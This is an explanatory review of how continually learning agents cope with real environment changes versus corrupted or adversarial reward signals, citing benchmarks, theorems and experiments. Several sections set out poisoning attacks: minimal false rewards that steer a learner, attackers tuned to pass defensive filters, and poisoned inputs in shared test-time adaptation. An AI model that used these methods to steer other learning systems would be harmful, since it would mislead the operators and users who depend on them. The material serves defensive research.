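An average can also hide a bad run. In *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary agent learning from partly random rewards averaged a return of about 805, but its worst-case return was 383. A company with a thousand separately learning robots should expect some to perform about as badly as that worst run. A test should also measure safety separately, because an agent may regain its speed by taking more risks. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) introduces tests with damaged walking robots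 and a sequence of robotic tasks in which the agent must stay within safety limits while earning reward.

### Balloch's experiments

Balloch built NovGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which a rule changes without warning after training. For instance, a yellow key opens a door during training, but only a blue key opens it afterwards. The agents keep learning throughout, their rewards remain correct, and the goal stays the same.

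One experiment compared ordinary PPO with ten versions that each added a different exploration method, to see which kinds of exploration help. After the key changed, PPO needed 1.5 million steps to recover, while a version with random noise in its network weights needed 0.97 million. When the thigh of a simulated walker grew from 0.15 to 0.3 metres, PPO took 3.4 million steps and the noisy version took 1.7 million. A version that rewarded the agent for curiosity about the effects of its own actions did much worse than PPO when lava became deadly, taking 7.6 million steps compared with 2.6 million. Balloch suggests that such curiosity may lead agents away from changes they did not cause.

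These times include only runs that converged both before and after the change. A method that recovers quickly in half its runs and never in the rest could look fast, so the test needs to report the share of runs that recovered along with the recovery times.

The results for harmless lava show another weakness. Six of the eleven agents, including PPO, had a recovery time of exactly 20,500 steps in every run, yet two of the six did not consistently find the shortcut across the lava. The measure required 95% of the maximum return, and in a similar maze the old route earned 98% as much as the shortcut. An agent could therefore probably pass the threshold without changing its route.

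A later experiment compared PPO with two agents that learn a model of their environment and train on experience simulated by that model. DreamerV2's model is a neural network, and its policy is trained entirely on simulated experience. WorldCloner, Balloch's design, learns explicit rules that it can revise after one contradictory observation, and it trains on a mix of 40% simulated and 60% real experience. The table gives the number of steps each agent needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

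| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | never | 83,000 |

DreamerV2 did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its model still predicted that lava was deadly, so training on the model's predictions gave the agent no reason to try crossing, and the old route still reached the goal. Good results on one kind of change are therefore weak evidence of good results on another. Three runs are also too few to distinguish close results, such as the two model-based agents' times when lava became deadly.

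Balloch also tested a method that trains an agent's world model and its policy on different selections of past experience. After a simulated walker's thigh shortened from 0.3 to 0.175 metres, this agent adapted about one and a half times as fast as one that sampled its experience evenly. It adapted no faster than an agent using an existing method that favours new and surprising experience.

### Current benchmarks

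Run and Ding warn that an environment with many varied levels tests adaptation only if conditions change during the agent's lifetime while records of the old conditions remain available. NS-Gym meets the first requirement in a range of standard control problems and grid worlds.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents that keep written notes between tasks. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, with 26 unannounced changes. Each agent works through the same tasks twice, once keeping its notes and once losing them after every task. Resource limits prevent the agent from rediscovering everything each time, and a hidden grader scores the results.

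Notes raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average score from 25 to 74, but it scored only 39 on the tasks where a change first took effect. Huang and colleagues also examined the notes themselves, since an agent may find a moved folder and finish the task without correcting the folder's location in its notes. After the first affected task, none of the 20 models had recorded more than 38% of the necessary updates.

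Their recovery-speed score depends on how soon an agent's notes contain all the new facts and the old ones that are still valid. An agent that first achieves this on the third of eight tasks scores 100 × (8 − 3 + 1)/8 = 75. Only the first success counts, so an agent that later loses the information keeps its 75. A deployer who cares about lasting recovery should also require the agent to keep meeting this criterion for a set period.

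Meinert and colleagues consider ten abilities desirable for lifelong learning, including long memory and bounded use of resources. They know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten. Successes on separate benchmarks do not establish that one agent can combine these abilities.

### Held-out changes and adaptive attackers

Developers who repeatedly test an agent against the same closed footpath may tune it to that footpath. They should reserve some kinds of change and some kinds of false feedback for a final test, and do no tuning after seeing the results. For example, if they developed the agent with stuck sensors, they should also test it with sensors that report the previous trip's reward.

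A test of deliberate attacks should train the attacker against the finished agent, including its defences, because a real attacker can study the agent. If the developers add a filter that discards extreme rewards, an attacker trained against the unfiltered agent may appear harmless because it relies on extreme values. An attacker trained against the filtered agent would learn to send smaller false rewards that pass the filter. The test should also state the corruption level allowed, such as 10% of steps.

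Sasnauskas and colleagues train a separate attacker for each task alongside the agent. The attacker alters the rewards in the agent's context, but the agent's score counts the true rewards it earns. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work, so their results apply only to faults that do not adapt to the agent.

### Clean training followed by corrupted deployment

In the experiments by Balloch and by Keplinger and colleagues, training is clean and the environment changes afterwards. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) does the same with robots that receive no reward after deployment. None of these designs introduces false rewards, so they test only recovery from distribution shift.

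Sasnauskas and colleagues corrupt rewards during deployment, but their proposed training procedure already includes attackers. The resulting agent therefore has experience with attacks that a clean-trained agent lacks.

Zhang and colleagues' main design puts the phases in the right order. Rewards are correct for the first 30% of training, random values replace 30% of the rewards during the next 40%, and correct rewards return for the last 30%. The agent isn't told when a phase ends. But all three phases are part of a single training run, so the agent may not have a settled policy when the corruption begins. In another version, every reward has the wrong sign for the first 30% of training, which tests recovery from a bad start.

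*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) trains an agent on corrupted rewards and tests it on clean episodes, the reverse of clean training followed by corrupted deployment. A simulated taxi learns while an adversary sometimes replaces its reward for a successful drop-off with a large penalty. After every 100 training episodes, the researchers freeze a copy of the agent and score it on 200 clean episodes. This tests whether an agent can learn a good policy from corrupted training, but not whether an agent that already has a good policy will keep it under corruption.

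A deployer can get a closer match by adding false rewards to Balloch's procedure. After clean training has converged, the deployer would run copies of the agent under four conditions: no change, a shift alone, false rewards alone, and both together. With false rewards alone, the delivery robot's frozen copy still earns 1,000. If the learning copy stays further below 1,000 than it does under no change, the false rewards caused the extra loss. With both together, the agent has to adapt to the closed footpaths while ignoring the faulty sensor.

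## Telling a changed world from a corrupted signal

When a clean-trained agent's reported rewards fall after deployment, the environment may have changed or the reward signal may be corrupted. In some cases, the agent cannot distinguish between the two, no matter how much more experience it gathers.

### Two worlds with identical data

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A or route B, and gets a reward of 1 for a successful trip and 0 for a failed one. During clean training, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%, so the robot learns to take A. After deployment, A appears to succeed only 40% of the time, while B's results stay the same.

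Building work may have cut A's true success rate to 0.4. Or A may still succeed 80% of the time, but a faulty sensor reports half of those successes as failures, so the reported success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In both cases, a trip on A is reported as a success with probability 0.4 and a trip on B with probability 0.5. A longer record would therefore allow a more precise estimate of A's reported rate, but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

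The best route depends on which explanation is true. In the changed world, B is better by 0.1 per trip. In the corrupted world, A is better by 0.3. Over 500 trips, the expected loss of true reward is:

| Policy | Changed world (A truly pays 0.4) | Corrupted world (A truly pays 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 150 |
| A on 75% of trips, chosen at random | 37.5 | 37.5 |

A frozen policy always takes A. An agent that treats its reports as accurate soon takes B almost every time. Because the data are the same in both worlds, any policy takes A on the same expected number of trips, n, in each. Its expected loss is 0.1n in the changed world and 0.3(500 − n) in the corrupted one. Both losses equal 37.5 at n = 375, and moving n either way makes one of them larger, so no policy has a better worst case. An agent can reach this limit by mixing the routes in that proportion,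 but it still can't tell which world it is in, so the expected loss grows to 375 over 5,000 trips.

A company that knows how often its sensors fail can do better on average. If p is the probability that the change is real, always taking A has an expected loss of 50p, and always taking B has an expected loss of 150(1 − p). Switching to B is better only when p is above 0.75, that is, when a real change is more than three times as likely as a fault.

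The true rate and the sensor can also both change. If A's true rate has fallen to 0.6 and the sensor misses a third of the successes, the reported rate is again 0.4, but A is still better than B. The operator therefore needs to know whether A's true rate is above 0.5, which is a narrower question than whether anything has changed.

### Trusted checks

The operator can settle the question by finding out what really happened on some trips from a source that the fault cannot affect. For example, staff could telephone customers. Suppose they check n trips on A and blame the sensor if more than 60% succeeded, since 0.6 is halfway between 0.4 and 0.8. They will reach the wrong verdict only if the success rate in their sample is off by at least 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives

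probability of error ≤ exp(−2 × n × 0.2²) = exp(−0.08n)

This falls below 1% when n exceeds ln(100)/0.08 ≈ 57.6, so 58 checks keep each kind of error below 1%. Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and an exact calculation for these two success rates shows that 30 checks are enough.

With the checks, the robot loses a total of 6.2 in the changed world, compared with 37.5 for the best policy without them. Of the 6.2, 5.8 comes from making 58 trips on the worse route and about 0.4 from the small risk of a wrong verdict. The company also has to pay for the telephone calls, which this total does not include.

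Comparing each check with the sensor's report on the same trip is even more efficient. In the corrupted world, 40% of trips on A are successes that the sensor reports as failures. The chance of finding no such mismatch in n checks is 0.6ⁿ, which is below 1% for n = 10. In the changed world the sensor is accurate, so a single mismatch rules that world out.

Halving the difference between two rates quadruples the number of checks needed, so telling a true rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6 by success rates alone takes 231 checks under the same bound.

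Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study the same trade-off in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with fixed but unknown average rewards. An attacker can alter any reward the learner sees, except those the learner verifies. Rangi, Xu and colleagues prove that restoring regret to the order it would have without an attack requires a number of checks proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds, and that this many is also sufficient. This number grows slowly, only doubling when T goes from a thousand to a million. For each inferior option, their methods need checks in proportion to log T/Δ², where Δ is the gap between its average reward and the best one.

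Their simplest method verifies every reward while it explores, then commits to the best option and ignores all later rewards. This amounts to clean training followed by a frozen policy. The proof assumes that true rewards never change, and a robot using this method would not detect that a footpath had closed after it committed. An operator working in changing conditions has to verify rewards again whenever a change seems likely.

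Limiting the number of checks weakens the protection. Rangi and colleagues show that if the attacker can corrupt rewards without limit, worst-case regret is at least proportional to T√(K/B), where T is the number of rounds, K the number of options and B the number of checks. Quadrupling the number of checks therefore only halves this lower bound.

### Corrupt reward decision processes

The two routes are a small case of a general problem. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task in terms of states, actions, dynamics and rewards. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C, which may differ from state to state. In a state s with true reward R(s), the agent observes

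R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

For an accurate sensor, C_s(r) = r. For the household robot in the shower, C_s(r) = 1 for every true reward r. The model also covers a sensor that fails some of the time, as long as the state includes the sensor's condition.

Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that nothing is known about the true rewards or the corruption. Under these assumptions, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, so if it earns a true total of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other.

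For example, suppose the best policy in the original world earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 20. The best policy in the mirror world then earns 80. An agent that earns 70 in the original world earns 30 in the mirror world, so its regret is 20 in the original and 50 in the mirror. The two regrets add up to 70 for any agent, so at least one is 35 or more.

After clean training, the agent can at first rule out the mirror world because it learned from rewards known to be true. But if a later change could have affected any reward and any sensor, those rewards are no longer enough to rule it out.

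Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues consider environments where only a few states have false rewards, good states are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They study an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. In some of these environments, its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this limit is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent settles in the state that looks best given its beliefs and cannot discover that this state is corrupt.

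*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that a similar ambiguity arises when an agent learns from an expert's actions instead of rewards. For example, an expert might be recorded as crossing the road 60% of the time and waiting 40%. The expert may have always crossed, with 40% of the records wrong, or may have crossed 75% of the time, with errors turning a fifth of all records into "waited" (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). Without knowing the error rate, the agent cannot tell which behavior to copy.

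### Assumptions and data that break the tie

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so it cannot check a falsely high reward against another source. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, a robot that receives a falsely high reward in the shower could leave and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing there was useful. Engineers could also evaluate the robot's past behaviour after it returns to the laboratory.

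If at most q states give false information, the agent can learn every state's true reward as long as it can get a report on that reward from a state known to be safe, or reports from more than 2q different states. With two faulty states, reports from five different states are enough, because at least three of the reports are correct and agree.

If the agent cannot get such data, it can still limit its loss by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method known as quantilisation. When good states are plentiful and the agent can stay in any of them, the best threshold limits average regret per step to

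1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the limit is about 0.06, and if 1% are, it is 0.19. Like taking A on 75% of trips, this hedges against corruption without identifying it. It offers little to a robot with only two routes.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that true rewards vary smoothly, so that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them. In the paper's small grid worlds, true rewards change by at most 1 between neighbouring squares, but in a few corrupt squares the observed reward is 11 when the true reward is 6. The algorithm flags the squares that most severely violate this limit and replaces their rewards with cautious estimates based on the other squares.

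An ordinary PPO agent went to the corrupt squares and earned a true reward of 48. With the algorithm it earned 64, as much as an agent that received the true rewards, although it needed about twice as many training episodes. But the designer has to supply a suitable measure of distance. The algorithm may also mistake an abrupt real change for corruption. For example, if a single bridge closes, its true reward drops while its neighbours' rewards stay the same.

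A known limit on the corruption level also rules out some explanations. If at most 5% of the reports on A can be false, A's true success rate is at most 0.45, so it must have fallen. Guarantees like those in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* depend on such a limit.

### Whether an agent uses the evidence

Additional data helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this on language models with a game in which one of two options earns a point each round. After the fourth round, the winning option may switch, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may happen. The model sees the scorekeeper's reports and one verified record, which gives a round's true result beside the reported one. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying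 never stops, so this record is enough to determine whether the scorekeeper is lying.

The larger models almost always caught a lying scorekeeper (Qwen2.5-72B in 100% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 99.6%), but they also often accused honest ones. When the options had swapped and the scorekeeper was honest, Qwen called the scorekeeper a liar in 58% of cases and Llama in 48%. When nothing had changed, the figures were 38% and 26%. Some of the errors after a swap may reflect trouble understanding the prompt, because both models also made mistakes there when the prompt stated the answer outright. Such trouble cannot explain Qwen's 38% error rate when nothing had changed, since Qwen answered all of those cases correctly when told what had happened.

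An agent with this bias would attribute real changes to false reports and fail to adapt. Even when the two Qwen models had correctly said that the reports were reversed, they still accepted the scorekeeper's report on a new pair of options at least 80% of the time. These models are old by late-2026 standards and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current agents may do much better. An operator can avoid the risk by using ordinary software to compare the record with the report.

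### Prediction errors as an alarm

An agent's other observations may show whether its surroundings have changed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, as its predecessor DreamerV2 did in Balloch's experiments.

After training, the model keeps predicting the robot's observations and rewards over the next 15 steps. The system calculates the average prediction error separately for observations and rewards. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts fine-tuning on new experience. It discards experience from before the change, because the old dynamics may no longer apply. Fine-tuning stops once the rewards, prediction errors and several internal training measures have settled.

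Domberg and Schildbach tested this on three robots:

- **A simulated two-legged walker.** They halved the gear ratio of a randomly chosen joint. In ten runs, the walker recovered most of its reward on average within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally.
- **A simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal.** They cut the speed of the motors in one hind leg to a third. The robot's gait stabilised after about 5,000 steps on average across nine runs. In another run it never did, and the system eventually gave up.
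- **A real model car.** Moving from simulation to a real track made the car drive jerkily and crash. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes, and its reward reached the simulated level after some 40,000 steps. The researchers then put socks on its rear wheels. Reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive more slowly.

These results support using prediction errors to detect changed dynamics. With a damaged leg, the body moves differently than the model predicts, and motion sensors record the difference regardless of the reward. However, every reward in these experiments was correct, and Domberg and Schildbach leave changes to the reward function for future work.

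The delivery robot's reward error is the same in both worlds, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Before the change, a model that predicts an average reward of 0.8 on A has a mean absolute error of 0.32 per trip. After the change, the error rises to 0.56 in both worlds. Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict 0.4, which lowers the error to 0.48. In the corrupted world, this drop would look like successful adaptation, although the model has only learned to predict the sensor's mistakes.

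Comparing the observation error with the reward error gives a better clue. If both rise, something physical has probably changed. If only the reward error rises, a faulty sensor or a change in what people want becomes more likely. This reasoning can fail, however. The socks reduced the car's grip and clearly lowered its reward, yet the average observation error hardly changed. A system that attributed this pattern to false rewards would have kept the car driving too fast. The error for one variable, the car's rate of turning, did rise sharply, so operators should monitor each variable separately as well as the average.

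False data can also mislead statistical methods that look for a sudden change in an average. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) points out that an attacker may create a false change or hide a real one, and that detection may be impossible if half or more of the data can be false. For the delivery robot, a smaller share can be enough. If 40% of the reports on A may be false, corruption alone can make a success rate of 0.8 look like 0.4. Researchers have worked mainly on finding changes in complete records. A deployed agent would need to detect changes in contaminated data as it arrives, a problem that *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) describes as comparatively unexplored.

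### Comparing several sources

A second source of feedback can expose a fault in the first. Suppose customers also confirm whether their parcels arrived. Their answers match the sensor in the changed world but contradict it on 40% of the trips along A in the corrupted world.

With more sources, an agent can learn how far to trust each one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply this to preference-based reinforcement learning, where people compare two recordings of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns a reward function that explains their choices. Their method gives each rater a trust value c. The probability that the rater prefers the first recording is

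P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the estimated total rewards of the two recordings. If the first is better by 2, a rater with c = 1 prefers it 88% of the time. A rater with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with c = −1 prefers it only 12% of the time. The method learns the rewards and trust values together. A rater who consistently opposes the current reward estimate acquires a negative trust value, and the method then reads that rater's answers in reverse. A consistent liar therefore provides useful information.

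The two-worlds problem also appears here. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so three honest raters and one liar produce the same data as three liars and one honest rater, all of whom want the opposite behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming an honest majority. Their method starts with all rewards equal and all raters equally trusted, so the larger group determines the direction of the first updates.

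The learner learned the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. Across many mixtures of ten raters, it learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

The method also improved behaviour in simulated robot tasks when one rater in four was adversarial. A robot arm trained with it swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, while the success rate stayed near zero with a method that weighted all raters equally. In a running task, the method scored about 800, compared with at most 570 for the alternatives. When a rater lied only some of the time, its trust value moved to near or slightly above zero, so the method largely ignored that rater's feedback.

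A clean-trained agent could use the rewards it has already learned to identify honest raters, without relying on a majority. That would be risky if people's wishes have changed. If honest raters now want the robot to avoid a playground, their answers would contradict the old rewards, and the method might treat these raters as adversarial and reverse their answers. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this case, but they found that results depended heavily on the initial reward estimates. When those estimates were large and random, the method learned the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one.

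A majority is also useful only if its members fail independently. Three sensors that share a faulty network connection may all report the same error, and a competitor may control dozens of customer accounts. The method gives each rater a single trust value, so it could miss a sensor that is wrong only in one courtyard.

### The Monitor-Trust-Regulator method

Zhang and colleagues try to detect unreliable feedback without trusted checks or a second source. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator method looks for signs in the agent's own learning, on the assumption that misleading rewards make it less consistent. It runs alongside an ordinary learning algorithm:

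1. **Monitor.** The system keeps a record of the last 50 updates. It measures how much the policy changes between updates, whether the agent keeps preferring the same action in a given state, and how much its uncertainty about what to do fluctuates.
2. **Trust.** Every 1,000 steps, a statistical method called a Gaussian mixture model uses these measurements to sort experiences into two groups. Each experience u receives a trust weight w(u) between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that it belongs to the more stable group.
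3. **Regulator.** The trust weight scales the effect of the experience on the agent's weights:

θ′ = θ − α w(u) ∇L(u; θ)

The method never discards an experience outright, and trust can rise again if learning becomes steadier. A trust weight of 0.2 would reduce a learning rate of 0.5 to 0.1, making the robot harder to mislead about the courtyard but slower to leave a blocked pavement. Trust weights work better than lowering the learning rate for every experience only if they are lower for false rewards than for true ones.

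### Results on HalfCheetah

Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using PPO as the learning algorithm. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps, and the results combine five runs. In one test, random values replaced 30% of the rewards. In another, this happened only in certain states, such as those where one of the runner's coordinates passed a threshold.

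| Corruption | Result | PPO | PPO with trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any state | Mean return (± spread) | 804.6 ± 136.6 | 854.4 ± 103.3 |
| In any state | Worst case | 383.1 | 633.5 |
| Only in certain states | Mean return (± spread) | 1,054.0 ± 181.6 | 1,914.3 ± 158.4 |

When corruption could occur in any state, trust weights raised the mean return by 49.8, or 6%. The spreads overlap heavily. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, the standard error of the difference is about 77, so chance could easily explain the improvement.

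The worst case improved much more, but it is unclear what that figure measures. Zhang and colleagues describe the spread in one place as variation between runs and in another as variation over the last ten evaluations. Neither description fits the worst case for ordinary PPO, which is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, because no value can be more than two standard deviations from the mean in a set of five, or more than three in a set of ten. The worst case must therefore come from a different or larger set of results, and may be a single bad evaluation instead of a bad run. A simpler version that monitored only changes in the policy had a better worst case (710.7) than the full method but a slightly lower mean (836.5).

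The result for corruption in certain states is much stronger, with a difference of 860 that is more than four times either spread. False rewards concentrated in one region may be easier to separate from the rest, although the study does not test that explanation. It also does not report results for either agent with correct rewards throughout, so readers cannot calculate how much of the lost return the method recovered. Trust weights might help even when every reward is true, by making updates steadier. Researchers could test this by running the method on clean rewards and comparing it with an agent that assigns the same trust weights to experiences at random.

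### What the trust weights detect

The method cannot solve the two-worlds problem because it calculates trust weights from the agent's data and how the agent learns from them, which are the same in both worlds. If half of A's successes always go missing, the agent will learn a success rate of 0.4 as steadily as if the rate had really fallen.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own tests raises the same difficulty. In the runs that began with reversed rewards, trust was low at first and rose once the correct rewards returned. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low trust to misleading feedback. But an agent that receives reversed rewards learns exactly as it would in a task where those rewards were true, so its trust weights cannot reflect whether the rewards are false. They can reflect how unsettled its learning is, and learning is usually unsettled at the start.

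Mistaking a real change in the world for corrupted feedback is just as important an error after deployment. When a footpath closes, a good agent has to change its policy quickly, and the monitor may classify the feedback as unreliable because of this. Low trust in the feedback would then slow the agent's recovery. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the rewards but never altered the robot or the task during a run, so their results do not show how large this effect would be.

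The experiments also don't test an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the method could send false rewards consistent enough to keep trust high, or disturb the rewards after a real change so that the agent gave little trust to the experience it most needed.

### Low entropy and false beliefs

Zhang and colleagues also argue that an agent can recover its performance while its false beliefs persist. Their evidence comes from a small neural network that sorts inputs into ten classes. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The remaining labels were correct, and the network finished with an accuracy of about 98%.

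Throughout training, they measured the entropy of the network's predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and low when it strongly favours one. It fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after they became correct. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the early errors left a lasting mark on the network's beliefs.

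Low entropy shows only that the network is confident. Suppose it gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The entropy is about 0.08, out of a maximum of 2.3, whether or not the favoured class is correct. A network that is correct 98% of the time should normally have low entropy, even if it has never seen a false label.

They also report that entropy distinguishes steps with false labels from later steps with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the probability of correctly ranking a random pair of steps, one from each group, so guessing would score 0.5. But all the false labels came early in training, and entropy tends to change as a network learns, so the score may reflect the difference between early and late training.

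A better test would train a second network on correct labels from the start and compare the two at the same accuracy. If the first network still gave the class 8 a higher probability than the second did when shown a 3, that would be evidence of a lasting error from the incorrect labels. The equivalent test for the delivery robot is to repair the sensor on A, then compare the robot's estimate for that route with the estimate of a copy that never received the false reports.

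## What an adversary can do to an agent that keeps learning

An attacker can steer a learning agent through its rewards, its observations or the behaviour of other agents. These attacks differ greatly in what the attacker must know and control, and some learners are much harder to steer than others. Freezing the agent removes most of this influence, but an opponent who finds a flaw in a frozen policy can exploit it repeatedly.

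### How false rewards become cheap

Suppose a competitor wants the delivery robot to use the courtyard, which earns 0.3 per trip on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of the pavement, which earns 0.8. The competitor can change the reward that the robot receives after each trip. If the competitor reports 0 for the pavement and leaves the courtyard's reward alone, it seldom has to intervene, because the robot seldom tries the pavement once it prefers the courtyard. Reporting 0.9 for the courtyard would also work, but the competitor would have to falsify the reward for every courtyard trip from then on.

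If the robot tries the pavement about √T times in T trips, the changes add up to 0.8√T. They total 80 over 10,000 trips and 800 over a million, so the average change per trip falls from 0.008 to 0.0008.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out when such an attack exists. They study linear Markov decision processes, which describe each state and action by a list of numbers called features, φ(s, a). The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the dynamics are linear in them too. The attacker chooses a target policy π† and looks for false weights θ† that make it look best by the largest possible margin ε:

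Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε

Here Q†(s, a) is the agent's expected total false reward after taking action a in state s. The inequality must hold for every non-target action in every state the target policy visits. The false rewards must also equal the true ones whenever the agent takes the target action, so the attacker doesn't alter any rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The size of the weights must stay within a fixed limit.

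Let ε* be the largest achievable margin. The attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if and only if ε* > 0. In the example, the courtyard stays at 0.3 and the pavement drops to 0, which already gives a margin of 0.3.

The attack works on any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Such a learner reliably finds the policy that earns the most observed reward, which under this attack is the attacker's policy.

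### Tasks that resist poisoning

When ε* is zero or negative, the total corruption the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences. Suppose the robot can drive at a slow, medium or fast speed, and its model assumes reward changes linearly with speed. The true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the attacker wants the robot to choose medium. In a linear model, the reward for medium is always halfway between the other two. If the attacker keeps medium at 0.5 and lowers fast to 0.4, slow has to rise to 0.6. The attacker can at best make all three rewards equal, so ε* = 0.

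An attacker who wants the robot to choose the slow speed can keep slow at 0.2 and lower fast to 0. This puts medium at 0.1, so slow leads by 0.1. How well the robot resists an attack therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as the task. This resistance also has a drawback, because a robot with this model could not learn that medium had truly become the best speed.

The basic result assumes that the attacker knows the features, dynamics and true rewards, and sees each state and action before replacing the reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give an attack for an attacker who must estimate these. Under further conditions, the amount of corruption it needs grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. As T increases from 10,000 to a million, T^(3/4) rises from 1,000 to about 32,000 but falls from 10% to about 3% of T.

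The learners in this analysis start without clean training. Clean training would force an attacker to corrupt more feedback early in the attack. If the robot averages all its experience and has made 300 clean pavement trips worth 0.8, the attacker needs 500 reports of 0 to bring the average down to the courtyard's 0.3. That number does not grow with the length of the deployment, so in a long enough deployment the false reports are still a small fraction of all trips. With a learning rate of 0.5, though, two false reports are enough, so an agent that adapts this quickly loses most of the protection that clean training gave it.

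Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition in simulations of a pendulum, the HalfCheetah runner and a car that must climb a hill. They calculated ε* from features that a neural network had learned. The attack produced the target behaviour, such as running backwards, in 97% to 100% of cases when ε* was positive, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases when it was not.

That makes ε* a useful check before deployment, but a verdict of "robust" was still wrong about one time in ten. Retraining the network on the same task could also change the verdict, because the network learned different features in each run. The theory does not cover agents that adapt through context, but Sasnauskas and colleagues have trained attackers that mislead those agents too.

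### Attacks through other people's inputs

Test-time adaptation learns from incoming observations rather than rewards, so an attacker cannot corrupt it by falsifying rewards. In a shared service, though, some of those observations may come from an attacker.

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) considers a service that collects images from many users into a batch, adapts its model to the batch and then classifies every image in it. The attacker is one of these users and cannot see or alter the others' images. They do not know which adaptation method the service uses, but they have a copy of the original model, which is realistic if the service started from a public one.

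The attacker's slightly altered images shift the model so that it gives a chosen wrong answer to other users' images that carry a particular visual mark. The attack worked about 90% of the time. Answers to unmarked images stayed close to their usual distribution, so the attack is hard to detect for an operator without correct labels, who cannot measure accuracy and can monitor little besides that distribution. Earlier attacks were easier to notice because they lowered accuracy in general or pushed a whole class of images towards one answer.

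An attacker who controls a small share of a batch can have a large effect on the model because many methods adjust it to batch averages. Suppose an internal feature averages 0 across 190 honest images, and an attacker adds ten images on which it equals 20. The attacker controls only 5% of the batch, but the average rises to 1, and the model then subtracts 1 from that feature for every honest image. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a few poisoned inputs substantially reduced accuracy on standard tests.

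Iftee and colleagues extend the threat to devices that never share their data. Each device adapts to its own images and sends the change in its weights to a server, which averages the changes and sends the result back to every device. The attacker controls one device, sees only the shared model and takes part only in some rounds. If ten devices contribute equally, the attacker's update is a tenth of the average, but all ten devices receive that average. Iftee and colleagues report substantial and lasting damage on many honest devices, even though the attacker kept its updates to an ordinary size.

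Defenders have tried several remedies. MedBN replaces the batch average with the median, which would stay near 0 in the example above, while SoTTA screens out suspect inputs. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a wrapper called SAFER that can be added to existing methods:

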